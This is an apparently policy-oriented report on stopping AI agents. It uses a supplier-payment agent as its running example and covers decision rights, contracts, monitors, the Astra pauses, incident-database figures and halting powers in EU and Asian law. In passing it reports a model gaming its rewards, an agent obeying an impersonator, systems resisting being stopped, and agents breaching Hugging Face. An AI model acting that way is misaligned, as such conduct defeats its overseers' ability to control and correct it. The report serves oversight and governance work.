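Suppose the monitor can freeze all outgoing payments at the bank for 15 minutes while staff check an alarm, and that a needless freeze costs $1,000. The hundred or so false alarms a year would cost about $100,000, far less than always pausing the agent, or always checking first if a faulty agent loses $10,000 a minute. A freeze costs the same however fast a faulty agent would lose money, so the company doesn't have to know the rate of loss before it acts.

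The rule is harder to apply when nobody answers within 15 minutes, because the company must then either release the payments without a check or let the machine extend its own halt. If the alarm has an 8% chance of being real and a real fault loses $10,000 a minute, releasing the payments costs an average of 0.08 × $10,000 = $800 a minute. Keeping them frozen costs about $67 a minute, so the freeze should continue while the system calls the next person on the list. If a real fault lost only $100 a minute, releasing them would cost an average of $8 a minute and would be the better default. Exchanges reopen without waiting for anyone because a long closure harms everybody who needs to trade, and prices often fall when nothing has malfunctioned.

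An attacker could exploit the freeze by sending one odd invoice every 15 minutes. This would block the company's payments for a whole working day and cost it 32 × $1,000 = $32,000, plus whatever suppliers charge for the delay. Exchanges allow each of their shorter halts only once a day, but if the company only capped the number of freezes, the attacker could use them up and then send the real fraudulent invoice. After the second freeze in a day, the monitor should instead require approval for each payment, so that legitimate payments can go out again.

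Reactor trips are an exception to the rule, since they shut down a whole plant for hours or days but should clearly be automatic. A machine can carry out a wide halt alone if no person could act before the harm became unacceptable, and if engineers have defined the safe state and tested how to reach it. Knight Capital needed such a halt in 2012, when its losses grew faster than anyone could decide how to respond. OpenAI's planned autonomous shutdowns for severe issues also seem justified for its research tests, where a needless stop mostly wastes the company's computing time.

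Unless customers have tested substitutes, the provider should leave the decision to withdraw a model from every customer to a person who is on call at all hours. Thousands of companies may have agents that rely on the model, some of them in hospitals and banks, and the provider can't know whether each agent has a safe state. A withdrawal would stop agents halfway through their work, and other systems that depend on them would halt in turn, much as the funds did in August 2015. The provider should still let its monitors block particular requests or accounts.

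## Deciding which people and companies may order a halt

When a halt needs human judgement, somebody must have the recognised authority to order it, called the decision right. Organisations usually give this right to anyone present, to a qualified operator, to an incident commander or to senior management.

| Who decides | Advantage | Drawback | For the agent that pays suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
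| Anyone present | Someone is already there | They may misread normal activity, or stop the system as a prank | Any clerk in the accounts department |
| Qualified operator | Knows the system and how to reach a safe state | May be busy keeping it running | The payments supervisor on shift |
| Incident commander | Hears from every team and coordinates their work | Needs time to take over and get briefed | A manager on call who takes charge when several teams or companies must act |
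| Senior management | Can weigh the effects on the whole company | Hard to reach, and far from the evidence | The finance director |

Suppose the payments supervisor can decide whether to pause the agent within 2 minutes, while the finance director needs 40 because someone has to find and brief them. If a fault costs $10,000 a minute, waiting for the director adds $380,000. Even if the supervisor paused the agent needlessly seven times for every real fault, at $50,000 each time, the company would still save money. The director should therefore set the rules for pausing in advance and personally make only the decisions that can wait.

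### Letting anyone start a halt

On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who notices a problem can pull a cord to call the team leader. The line keeps moving while the leader tries to fix the problem. If it isn't fixed by the time the car reaches the end of the worker's station, up to about a minute later, that section of the line stops automatically. At Toyota's Kentucky plant in the early 1990s, a worker typically pulled the cord about a dozen times a shift, and only about one of those pulls stopped the line.

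A worker can pull the cord over a slight doubt because a mistaken pull usually takes only a minute of the leader's time. The line also stops if the leader does nothing, so a slow or absent leader cannot block a halt. OpenAI similarly requires staff to pause an activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

The payment company should adopt a version of Toyota's cord that halts payments immediately. Toyota can let the line run for another minute because a badly fitted door stays in the factory, where someone can repair it, but payments leave the company. A clerk's report should therefore freeze payments at the bank for 15 minutes while the supervisor checks the report. A needless freeze costs $1,000, whereas letting a faulty agent run for those 15 minutes costs $150,000.

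People with the authority to order a halt also need the means to do it. Perez found that the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 allowed everyone likely to be near an obstruction to signal danger, and required engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others to carry explosive charges on duty. If a train broke down, the guard at the rear had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless a signal box was nearer, and lay charges on the rails to warn the next train.

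Perez contrasts this with an imagined kitchen fire. An agent lets an internet-connected oven overheat, and the only person at home is a child who has no account and doesn't know how the system works. The child needs a switch on the oven. Similarly, a clerk without a login to the payment system needs a button or phone number that doesn't require a login.

### When a stop button should only send a message

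A British law of 1868 required railways to give passengers a way to communicate with the crew, but not a way to stop the train. Later alarms did stop trains, and a handle from 1933 was labelled "to stop train pull handle". On current trains, the alarm applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. This division is sensible because a passenger who smells smoke may not realise that stopping in a tunnel could make escape harder.

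Passengers who pull an alarm need to know that someone has received it. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Investigators found that fear spread because passengers "perceived little or no response". In 2023, around 100 passengers left a train at Clapham Common in a similar way.

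When a clerk reports a problem, the payment company should tell them within a minute or so that a named person is dealing with it. A clerk who hears nothing may give up, or may unplug the server in the middle of a batch.

### Recommending a shutdown and ordering one

In August 2012, staff at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leak in a pipe. They kept the unit running while they looked for the source. After more than two hours, the pipe ruptured and the escaping vapour caught fire.

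California then changed its rules for oil refineries. Since October 2017, employers have had to give every employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown over a safety hazard in the process, and give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. Federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to qualified operators, while other workers have only the right to refuse dangerous work.

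This arrangement suits systems that an untrained person could make more dangerous by stopping them badly. For the payment agent, it suits a full pause better than a short freeze at the bank, because a full pause can leave a batch half paid. A recommendation achieves little if the operator can ignore it, so the supervisor should have to answer each one within the 15-minute freeze and write down the reason for any refusal. The clerk should also be free to take a refusal to a second person.

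### Commanders and senior managers

American fire services developed the role of incident commander in the 1970s, after agencies struggled to coordinate on large fires. The commander directs the response until they formally hand over to someone else, even if a more senior colleague arrives. Many technology companies manage outages in much the same way.

The payment company needs a commander when several people must act in a fixed order to carry out a halt, such as a bank employee who cancels payments, an engineer who copies logs and a provider that stops the model. Without a commander, the engineer might shut down the server before copying the logs. But nobody should wait for the commander before freezing payments.

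The Piper Alpha disaster shows what can happen when a local manager consults head office during an emergency. On 6 July 1988, an explosion set fire to this North Sea oil platform, which shared pipelines with two others, Claymore and Tartan. Both kept pumping oil, which helped to feed the fire. Claymore's manager continued production for about an hour while he consulted managers on shore. The disaster killed 167 people. A standing order to stop pumping whenever a connected platform was on fire would have let him stop without consulting them.

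Senior managers are better placed to decide on halts that are wide-ranging and not urgent. Delaying a new model for a month affects customers, staff and investors, and taking a day to decide does little harm if the model is not running in the meantime.

### When people have authority but do not use it

Every rider who passed Steven McCluskey while he was trapped on the Boston escalator in February 2026 had the authority to stop it, and the button was beside them. Two riders briefly tried to free him and then left, and nobody called for help until he had been trapped for about twenty minutes. People usually do step in, so indifference does not fully explain what happened. Perez cites a study of security camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Some riders were willing to help McCluskey but did not press the button, perhaps because they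 never thought of it.

If an aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise out of position late in its approach, airline rules clearly require the crew to go around, meaning to climb away and try again. According to a Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites, crews do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, even though they have the training and authority to do it. Most unstable approaches still end in a normal landing, so pilots can come to believe the rule is too cautious, much as the staff at La Porte learned to disregard gas alarms after harmless leaks.

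The payment agent's monitor raises about nine real alarms a year. A supervisor who followed the rules as rarely as pilots do would pause the agent for a real alarm about once every four years.

The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. The monitor's automatic freeze goes further, because the supervisor then has to act to release the money rather than to stop it. The payment company should also count every time a trigger occurred and nobody halted the agent, even if no harm followed. If it examines only its losses, it will miss nearly all of these cases.

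### Protecting honest mistakes and punishing misuse

People who follow a good rule for halting will often turn out to be wrong. If a faulty agent would cause $10,000 of damage a minute, the threshold for pausing it before checking is a 25% chance that something is wrong, so a supervisor who pauses it right at that threshold will be mistaken three times out of four. At $100,000 a minute, the threshold is about 3%, and the supervisor will be mistaken about 97% of the time.

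A manager who judges these decisions by their results will therefore punish people for doing their job. Suppose the supervisor dreads a reprimand as much as a $400,000 loss to the company. The supervisor then sees the cost of a false stop as $450,000 instead of $50,000, which raises the threshold at $10,000 a minute from 25% to 75%. The company should judge the decision by whether the evidence at the time met the trigger. It should put this protection in writing and extend it to contractors, who are easier to dismiss, and to clerks whose recommendations the supervisor rejected.

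Deliberate misuse, however, can be punished. The alarm handle of 1933 carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use, and activating a railway alarm "without reasonable cause" is still an offence. That wording protects a passenger who mistakes steam for smoke, but not someone who sets off the alarm out of boredom. The British operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

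People can be punished for misusing a stop button only if someone knows who pressed it. Perez points out that when anyone can stop an escalator, it may be impossible to find out who did. The payment company can record the name of everyone who orders a freeze, as long as staff trust the company not to use the record to punish honest mistakes.

### Contracts between the companies involved

If the payment company finds that the model itself is faulty, it can stop its own agent and warn the provider, but other companies' agents will keep running until the provider or those companies stop them.

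In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says that some customers now ask AI vendors for contract terms that let them stop a system. They cannot shut it down themselves because the software no longer runs on their own premises. Large companies do not always know when a vendor has switched on an AI feature.

Arthur Sidney argues in Nextgov that contracts determine whether a public agency gets usable logs, notice of changes, test information and the right to intervene. If the terms are weak, he warns, the government may be "surrendering control".

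The payment company should ask for at least these terms:

- The provider stops processing the agent's requests within five minutes of a genuine order, at any hour.
- The provider warns the company before changing the model, and at once if it finds a fault that could affect payments.
- The bank freezes outgoing payments on request and cancels those still on hold.
- The provider and the cloud company keep their logs for an agreed period and hand over copies after a halt.
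- Nobody owes damages for a halt ordered in good faith.

A small customer may not get all of this from a large provider. The bank's freeze matters most because it stops the losses even if nobody at the provider answers the phone.

Providers can also halt a customer's agent without asking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that stop possibly unauthorised actions by Astra, a powerful model it was then preparing to release. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action before continuing. When a program calls the model directly, as the payment agent's program does, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitors may wrongly stop long-running agent tasks. The payment company should therefore assume that its agent may stop halfway through a batch, and should practise finding out which suppliers it has paid.

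### A shared plan for stopping

Separate contracts do not ensure that the companies will work together. The payment company may have agreements with the provider, the cloud company and the bank, while those three have none with one another. Perez finds no law that requires all the firms behind one agent to cooperate in stopping it. The EU's AI Act does require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance, but does not cover their duties to each other when the system must stop.

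Perez proposes an interruption plan, agreed before the agent starts work, that binds every party needed for the halt. For the payment agent, the plan should assign each step to a named role, with a deputy and a phone number that someone answers at night. It should also state the order of the steps and how long each may take. After completing a step, each company should report what has stopped and what is still running. Otherwise the commander may assume the agent is in a safe state when the cloud company has only received the request.

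The plan can cover only the companies that know they are involved. When Hugging Face found intruders in its systems in July 2026, it had no way to know that it should call OpenAI. Providers therefore also need a public emergency contact, with staff who can investigate a report from a stranger.

### Proving that a stop order is genuine

The more people who may order a halt, the easier it is to impersonate one of them. Perez describes a stranger who changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his orders to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrative privileges.

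Whoever receives a stop order should check that it comes from the person named in it and that this person is allowed to order that measure. A clerk, for example, may freeze payments for 15 minutes but not shut down the agents of four subsidiaries. The bank can check by calling back on a number in the shared plan, and programs can use digital signatures. The agent should never decide whether an order is valid. Perez recommends keeping these checks, and the means of stopping the agent, outside the agent's control.

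Checking identity takes time, so the amount of proof required should depend on the measure. Suppose the bank needs five minutes to verify a caller who asks it to freeze payments. If the order is genuine and the agent is faulty, waiting costs $50,000 at $10,000 a minute. A needless freeze costs $1,000, so the bank should freeze payments before verifying the caller if there is more than about a 2% chance that the order is justified. A needless full pause costs $50,000, which raises the threshold to 50%.

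A stop order should also do nothing except stop the system. The stranger did most of the damage by having files deleted and gaining administrative privileges, and a halt requires neither. Anyone who wants to delete data, change passwords or restart the agent should have to fully prove their identity.

### The coalition against Conficker

A voluntary coalition once interrupted a harmful program running on computers all over the world. The program, Conficker, was a worm, which means it copied itself from one computer to another, and it began to spread in November 2008. Infected computers checked 250 internet addresses a day for new instructions. The worm generated these addresses from the date, so the coalition could work them out in advance and register them first.

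Perez describes how the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates internet addresses, brought together antivirus companies, service providers and the organisations that register addresses. The worm's creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 domains. Many of these were national domains such as .uk, so the coalition needed help from many more countries.

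The coalition largely kept the worm's creators from giving it new instructions, but millions of computers remained infected. The coalition also "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", one participant recalled, because members would quit. A single uncooperative registry could have left the creators an address for sending instructions.

Conficker was an easier case than a faulty commercial agent, because none of the companies profited from the worm. A cloud company asked to shut down a customer's server would lose revenue and might face a lawsuit, so it has good reason to wait for proof that the request is justified. This risk of delay is a strong argument for making the plan binding, at least for agents that could do serious harm to outsiders.

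### What the leading developers commit to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a published framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release. Perez finds that none of the three provides for halting a model that is already running.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two of the three scenarios it considers for what competitors might do. Under the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company withholds a model from release if the risk is unacceptable. Under earlier versions of these policies, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and internal councils at Google reviewed DeepMind's plans.

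The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability. Perez notes that OpenAI also commits to halting development of such a model until it has specified suitable safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decisions.

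This resembles a clinical trial, in which a board advises and the sponsor decides, but OpenAI's advisers are leaders within the company. The group also needs good assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says the team still exists.

The companies sometimes halt their own work, but outsiders may not hear of it until much later. In February 2026, Anthropic reversed some of a model's training after finding that the model was gaming its rewards, and in April it froze some of its training environments. It announced neither step at the time and disclosed both in August.

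Microsoft's more general Responsible AI Standard, from 2022, comes closer to covering a running system. In it, Microsoft asks developers to describe how features can be turned off and how long the change takes to reach every place where the system runs. But Perez finds that none of the four companies' frameworks requires developers to build the ability to stop a running system.

### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

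After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI halted much of its own research. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It reviewed the workloads one by one before letting them resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release.

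In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced a pause on some internal activities involving Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026). The pause applied only to activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools.

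On 18 August, many Astra workloads and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. The company started that run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

These graded measures seem reasonable, because a total halt would also have stopped the tests OpenAI needed to judge the risk. They also show that the framework's commitment to halt development may require little, because the halt lasts only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI announced stricter controls along with its first warning about Astra.

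In its statements about Astra, OpenAI does not say who ordered the pauses. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, so the decision appears to have been the company's own.

Urgent alerts in OpenAI's research go to its safety, security and research teams, but the company has not specified whether one team can order a pause alone. OpenAI should allow this, because otherwise the research team, whose work a pause would interrupt, could delay one that the other two teams want.

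Because of these alerts and the monitors on Astra, OpenAI's practice covers models in operation better than its framework does. The company plans to revise the framework to bring its safeguards together. The new version should name the person who may, at any hour, withdraw a released model from all customers.

### Who may halt the payment agent

The table below assigns the decision rights for the payment agent, assuming a fault loses $10,000 a minute. Confirming a halt means checking that it has taken effect and deciding whether to keep, widen, narrow or lift it. Confirmation happens after the halt has begun, so it never delays the order. Nobody may confirm a halt they ordered. If the person who must confirm does not answer, the halt continues while the system calls their deputy.

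| Measure | Who may order it | Trigger | For how long | Who must confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one batch | The monitor or any employee | One suspicious payment, with no sign that others are affected | Until someone has phoned the supplier, and no more than one working day | A second clerk, the same day |
| Freeze all payments at the bank | The monitor or any employee | An alarm, or a reasonable belief that payments are going wrong | 15 minutes, or longer if nobody answers | Payments supervisor, within 15 minutes |
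| Require approval for every payment | Payments supervisor, or the monitor after two freezes in a day | Staff cannot clear an alarm within 15 minutes, or freezes keep recurring | One day, renewable | Commander on call, the same day |
| Withdraw the payment credential | Payments supervisor | Payments leave without approval or a matching order | Until staff have issued and tested a new credential | Commander, within an hour, after the bank reports that the account is closed to the agent |
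| Pause the agent | Payments supervisor or commander | The agent edits its records or interferes with its monitor, or a narrower halt fails | Until the agent meets the conditions for restarting | Finance director, within four hours |
| Pause the agents at all four subsidiaries | Commander | Two subsidiaries report the same fault, or staff trace a fault to a shared update | 24 hours, renewable by the finance director | Finance director, within four hours, after each subsidiary reports that its agent has stopped |
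| Withdraw the model from all customers | The provider's duty manager; the payment company can only ask | A fault in the model threatens serious harm to many customers or outsiders, and narrower blocks will not contain it | Until the provider has shown that its fix works | A senior executive at the provider, within an hour; each customer checks that its own agents are in a safe state |

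## Legal powers to halt AI systems, and how often systems are stopped

The payment company can decide who may halt its own agent, but not anyone else's. If a company won't stop a harmful system, someone outside the company needs the legal power to intervene. Few laws grant that power, and most of those that do take days or weeks to apply.

### What stops harmful systems

Perez looked for cases in which AI systems were stopped in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. It lists reports of harm, or near harm, that would not have happened without an AI system. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental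 to the harm, leaving 1,213.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of the 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private organisation, such as the developer, withdrew or suspended it | 76 | 6.3% |
| A government agency gave an order | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court gave an order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud company cut it off | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 | 2.6% |

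Only 32 of the 241 stops came from built-in cut-offs, which are closest to what people mean by a kill switch. Companies chose to make 110 of the stops themselves, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 because it was producing racist posts. Agencies and courts ordered the other 99. In 2022, for example, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

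A withdrawal after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. In 2016, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop. Yet Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, does count. The two cases look similar, so the distinction between a stop and a late reaction is probably unclear in other cases too.

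### Missing authority and missing technology

The models also classified each incident by whether anyone could have stopped the system. No incident was classified as impossible to stop in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, a means of stopping it was available but nobody used it. In another 506, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to make someone use it. In the remaining 126, the technology was missing.

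Perez cites COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, as one example of missing authority. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but American courts went on using it for bail and sentencing for years. Neither the judges who heard challenges nor any other body halted it. Missing technology, by contrast, allowed a Tesla on Autopilot to drive under a white lorry in 2016, killing the car's driver. The car's cameras did not distinguish the lorry from a bright sky, and nothing then available would have detected the danger in time.

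The balance depends on the kind of harm and the kind of system. The table divides the same 632 incidents in two ways.

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By system** | | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
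| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

For agents and for physical harm, the missing element was usually the means of stopping the system. But this is weak evidence about agents like the one that pays suppliers, because Perez also counts driverless cars and patrolling robots as agents, and only 6 of the 30 agents that lacked the technology were software agents. Perez did not register this breakdown in advance and treats it as exploratory.

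Agents were stopped in 32% of their incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assist a decision and 18% for other systems. People may be warier of systems that act alone, or the risks may be greater, but the data don't show which explanation is right. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. One was a Cruise taxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the other was the chatbot Grok, which kept raising a political subject in 2025 despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The data end in May 2026, so they do not include the breach of Hugging Face.

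### How far to trust the figures

The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for these three questions. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. The finding that most systems were never stopped is therefore more reliable than the explanation of what was missing.

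When the models disagreed and no other rule decided the answer, Perez chose the one less favourable to the argument that stops are rare. Choosing the other answer would raise the share of incidents without a stop from 80% to about 86%. The share was 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. Agreement between the models does not guarantee a correct answer, and Perez changed five of the 24 mostly difficult cases rechecked after the models had agreed on them.

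Many of the disagreements were about companies that could have switched off their own systems but had no duty to. One coder might record this as an available stop that nobody used, while another might record that no one had the authority to require a stop. The models split this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. The "missing authority" label can therefore cover incidents in which a company was free to stop its system and chose not to.

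The classification of deepfakes affects the result even more. A coding rule classed harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, on the ground that the main things missing were a duty to remove the content and a remedy that worked across borders. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. Counting those 249 as missing technology instead would lower missing authority's share of the 632 cases from 80% to 41%. Leaving them out altogether would lower it to 67%.

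Perez tests a smaller change, reversing only the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement between the models, and gets 68% to 77%. According to the coding instructions, nobody can reliably screen out such content beforehand, which is an argument for the larger change. Authority still seems to be the more common gap outside deepfakes, but the estimate of "four times out of five" is too precise.

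A database of failures also misses the halts that worked. Suppose AI systems go wrong 1,000 times, and staff quietly halt the system in 900 of those cases. The other 100 cases reach the database, and in 80 of those nobody ever stopped the system. The database would show that 80% were never stopped, when the true figure was 8%. It includes some near misses but does not label them, so nobody knows how many there are. The 80% therefore does not measure the chance that a given halting arrangement will fail.

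The same bias affects the comparison between kinds of stop, because court judgments and agency orders are public, while a built-in cut-off that prevents harm by freezing a bad payment doesn't make the news. Built-in stops are therefore probably more common than 32 in 241.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez also surveyed 40 instruments that govern AI, including laws, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement: the EU's AI Act, two Korean Acts, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

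The survey counts a provision if it lets somebody order the interruption of a system or service, or requires somebody to carry out an interruption or make one possible. It excludes reporting duties, general penalties, and action against a single user, which leaves the system running for everyone else. It also excludes laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so it omits the power California's DMV used to halt Cruise and Waymo. The count therefore measures how much AI law deals with stopping systems, and understates what governments can halt.

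The figure of seven of forty also depends on what the forty include. Thirteen are American state laws on companion chatbots, all addressing the same problem. They require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires the operator to end a conversation. Another twelve are international instruments, technical standards and corporate frameworks, few of which are binding. Excluding those twelve and counting the chatbot laws as one changes the figure to seven of sixteen.

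Of the seven, only the AI Act, the older Korean Act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or to someone's right to use a system. For example, California's Act gives a provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. Perez finds no instrument in force that covers an agent's servers, processors or power supply.

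### The EU's AI Act after the 2026 amendments

Under the European Union's AI Act, some halts fall to the companies that run AI systems and others to the authorities that supervise them. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules for halts by companies.

| Article | Who acts | Trigger | What the halt covers | Speed | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | The person assigned to oversee a high-risk system | That person's judgement | The running system, through a stop button or similar | At once, if it works | December 2027 or August 2028 |
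| 20 | Provider | Reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act | The system, which the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall | "Immediately" | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk even when used as instructed | The deployer's own use | "Without undue delay" | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 79 | National authority | An evaluation finds that a risky system breaks the Act | The system's presence on the market, including by recall | Up to 15 working days after the order | August 2026 |
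| 82 | National authority | A high-risk system obeys the Act but is still dangerous | Whatever is needed to remove the risk | A period the authority may set | August 2026 |
| 93(1)(c) | European Commission | "Where necessary and appropriate" | A general-purpose model's presence on the market | No set period | August 2026 |

The first three apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. High-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore launch a system without a stop button in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years.

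The amendments did not change Articles 79, 82 or 93, but the delay to the high-risk classification rules weakens Articles 79 and 82. According to a recital that Springlex (2024) reproduces, the Article 79 procedure covers high-risk systems, banned systems, and systems that present a risk and break the transparency rules. The rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, it seems that authorities can use Article 79 only against the other two groups and cannot use Article 82 at all.

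The Article 79 process is also slow. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, the authority first evaluates the system, then requires corrective action if it finds a breach, and imposes its own restrictions only if the operator fails to act. The authority can give the operator less than 15 working days to act, but the Act sets no deadline for the evaluation. At $2 million a day, the payment agent would pay out $30 million in 15 working days.

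The payment agent probably falls outside most of these provisions. The high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and paying invoices does not clearly belong on it. Unless the agent breaks a ban or a transparency rule, the only public halting power that could affect it is the Commission's power over the model it runs on.

**Banned systems.** The EU can now remove one class of system outright. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if generating such material is the system's purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and repeatable result that the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent. The ban supplies some of the authority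 that was missing in the deepfake cases.

The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) puts the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of enforcement for most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and for systems built into very large online platforms. A national authority that suspects a breach by such a system can only ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Having one supervisor for one large company makes sense, but four months is a long wait for a reply about a system that is doing harm.

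**General-purpose models.** Under *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Perez points out that the request is binding, because a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal could stop many agents at once, but it would not affect copies that customers had already downloaded.

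The Commission is likely to use this power rarely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls it the most extreme case and notes that the Commission can instead make a provider's own promises legally binding. The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its "first tool of choice", and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) expects the Commission to use formal powers only if talks fail to resolve its concerns. Talks suit a dispute about documentation, but the Commission should skip them when a model is helping to cause harm. The Act allows this because dialogue before a request is optional.

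The Act can also give the duty to halt a system to a company that lacks the means to do it. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the legal provider, but the original developer may still run the model. The amended Article 25 lists what the original developer owes the new provider, including documentation, known failures and access for testing. The list does not include stopping the system at the new provider's request, so the contract between them has to require it.

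### Korea, Vietnam and China

| Law | Who may order a halt | Trigger | What the halt covers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The running system and the service | No deadline, but the recipient must comply unless it has good cause |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI (January 2026) | The Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a breach | The company's provision of the system | After the investigation |
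| Vietnam, Law on AI (March 2026) | The competent state agency | A serious incident | The running system, and its presence on the market | "When necessary" |
| China, generative AI rules (2023) | The relevant regulators | The company refuses to correct a breach, or the circumstances are serious | The service | Usually after warnings and an order to correct |
| China, rules on human-like AI services (July 2026) | The relevant regulators | The company refuses to correct a breach, or the circumstances are serious | The service | Usually after warnings and an order to correct |

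Of the legal powers in force, Korea's emergency shutdown, which dates from 2020, comes closest to letting the state stop an AI system directly. Its trigger is clear and does not depend on the company's judgement. But any central agency may use the power, so no single agency is clearly responsible for being ready to use it. The Minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company ordered to shut down a system may have no way to do so. The power also covers only danger to life and body, so an AI payment agent could bankrupt its owner without meeting the trigger.

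After a serious incident in Vietnam, developers and providers must "promptly" fix, suspend or recall the system, and the state can order a suspension without waiting for them to fail to act. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, the state can also act on a risk of serious harm alone, before any incident. This power ends in March 2027 for most systems and in September 2027 for those in healthcare, education and finance. It would be worth keeping, since the permanent power requires an incident first.

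The Chinese rules are mainly about controlling information. Under the 2023 rules, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it. The 2026 rules, which apply to services that imitate human interaction, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and store the relevant records. Perez finds no other legal instrument in force that covers what to preserve when a system stops.

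### Reporting deadlines and machine speed

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but give no one the power to halt a model. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, but neither law specifies what those offices should do after receiving one.

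The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 took about 160 recorded actions an hour. At that rate, agents could take many actions before an incident report is due.

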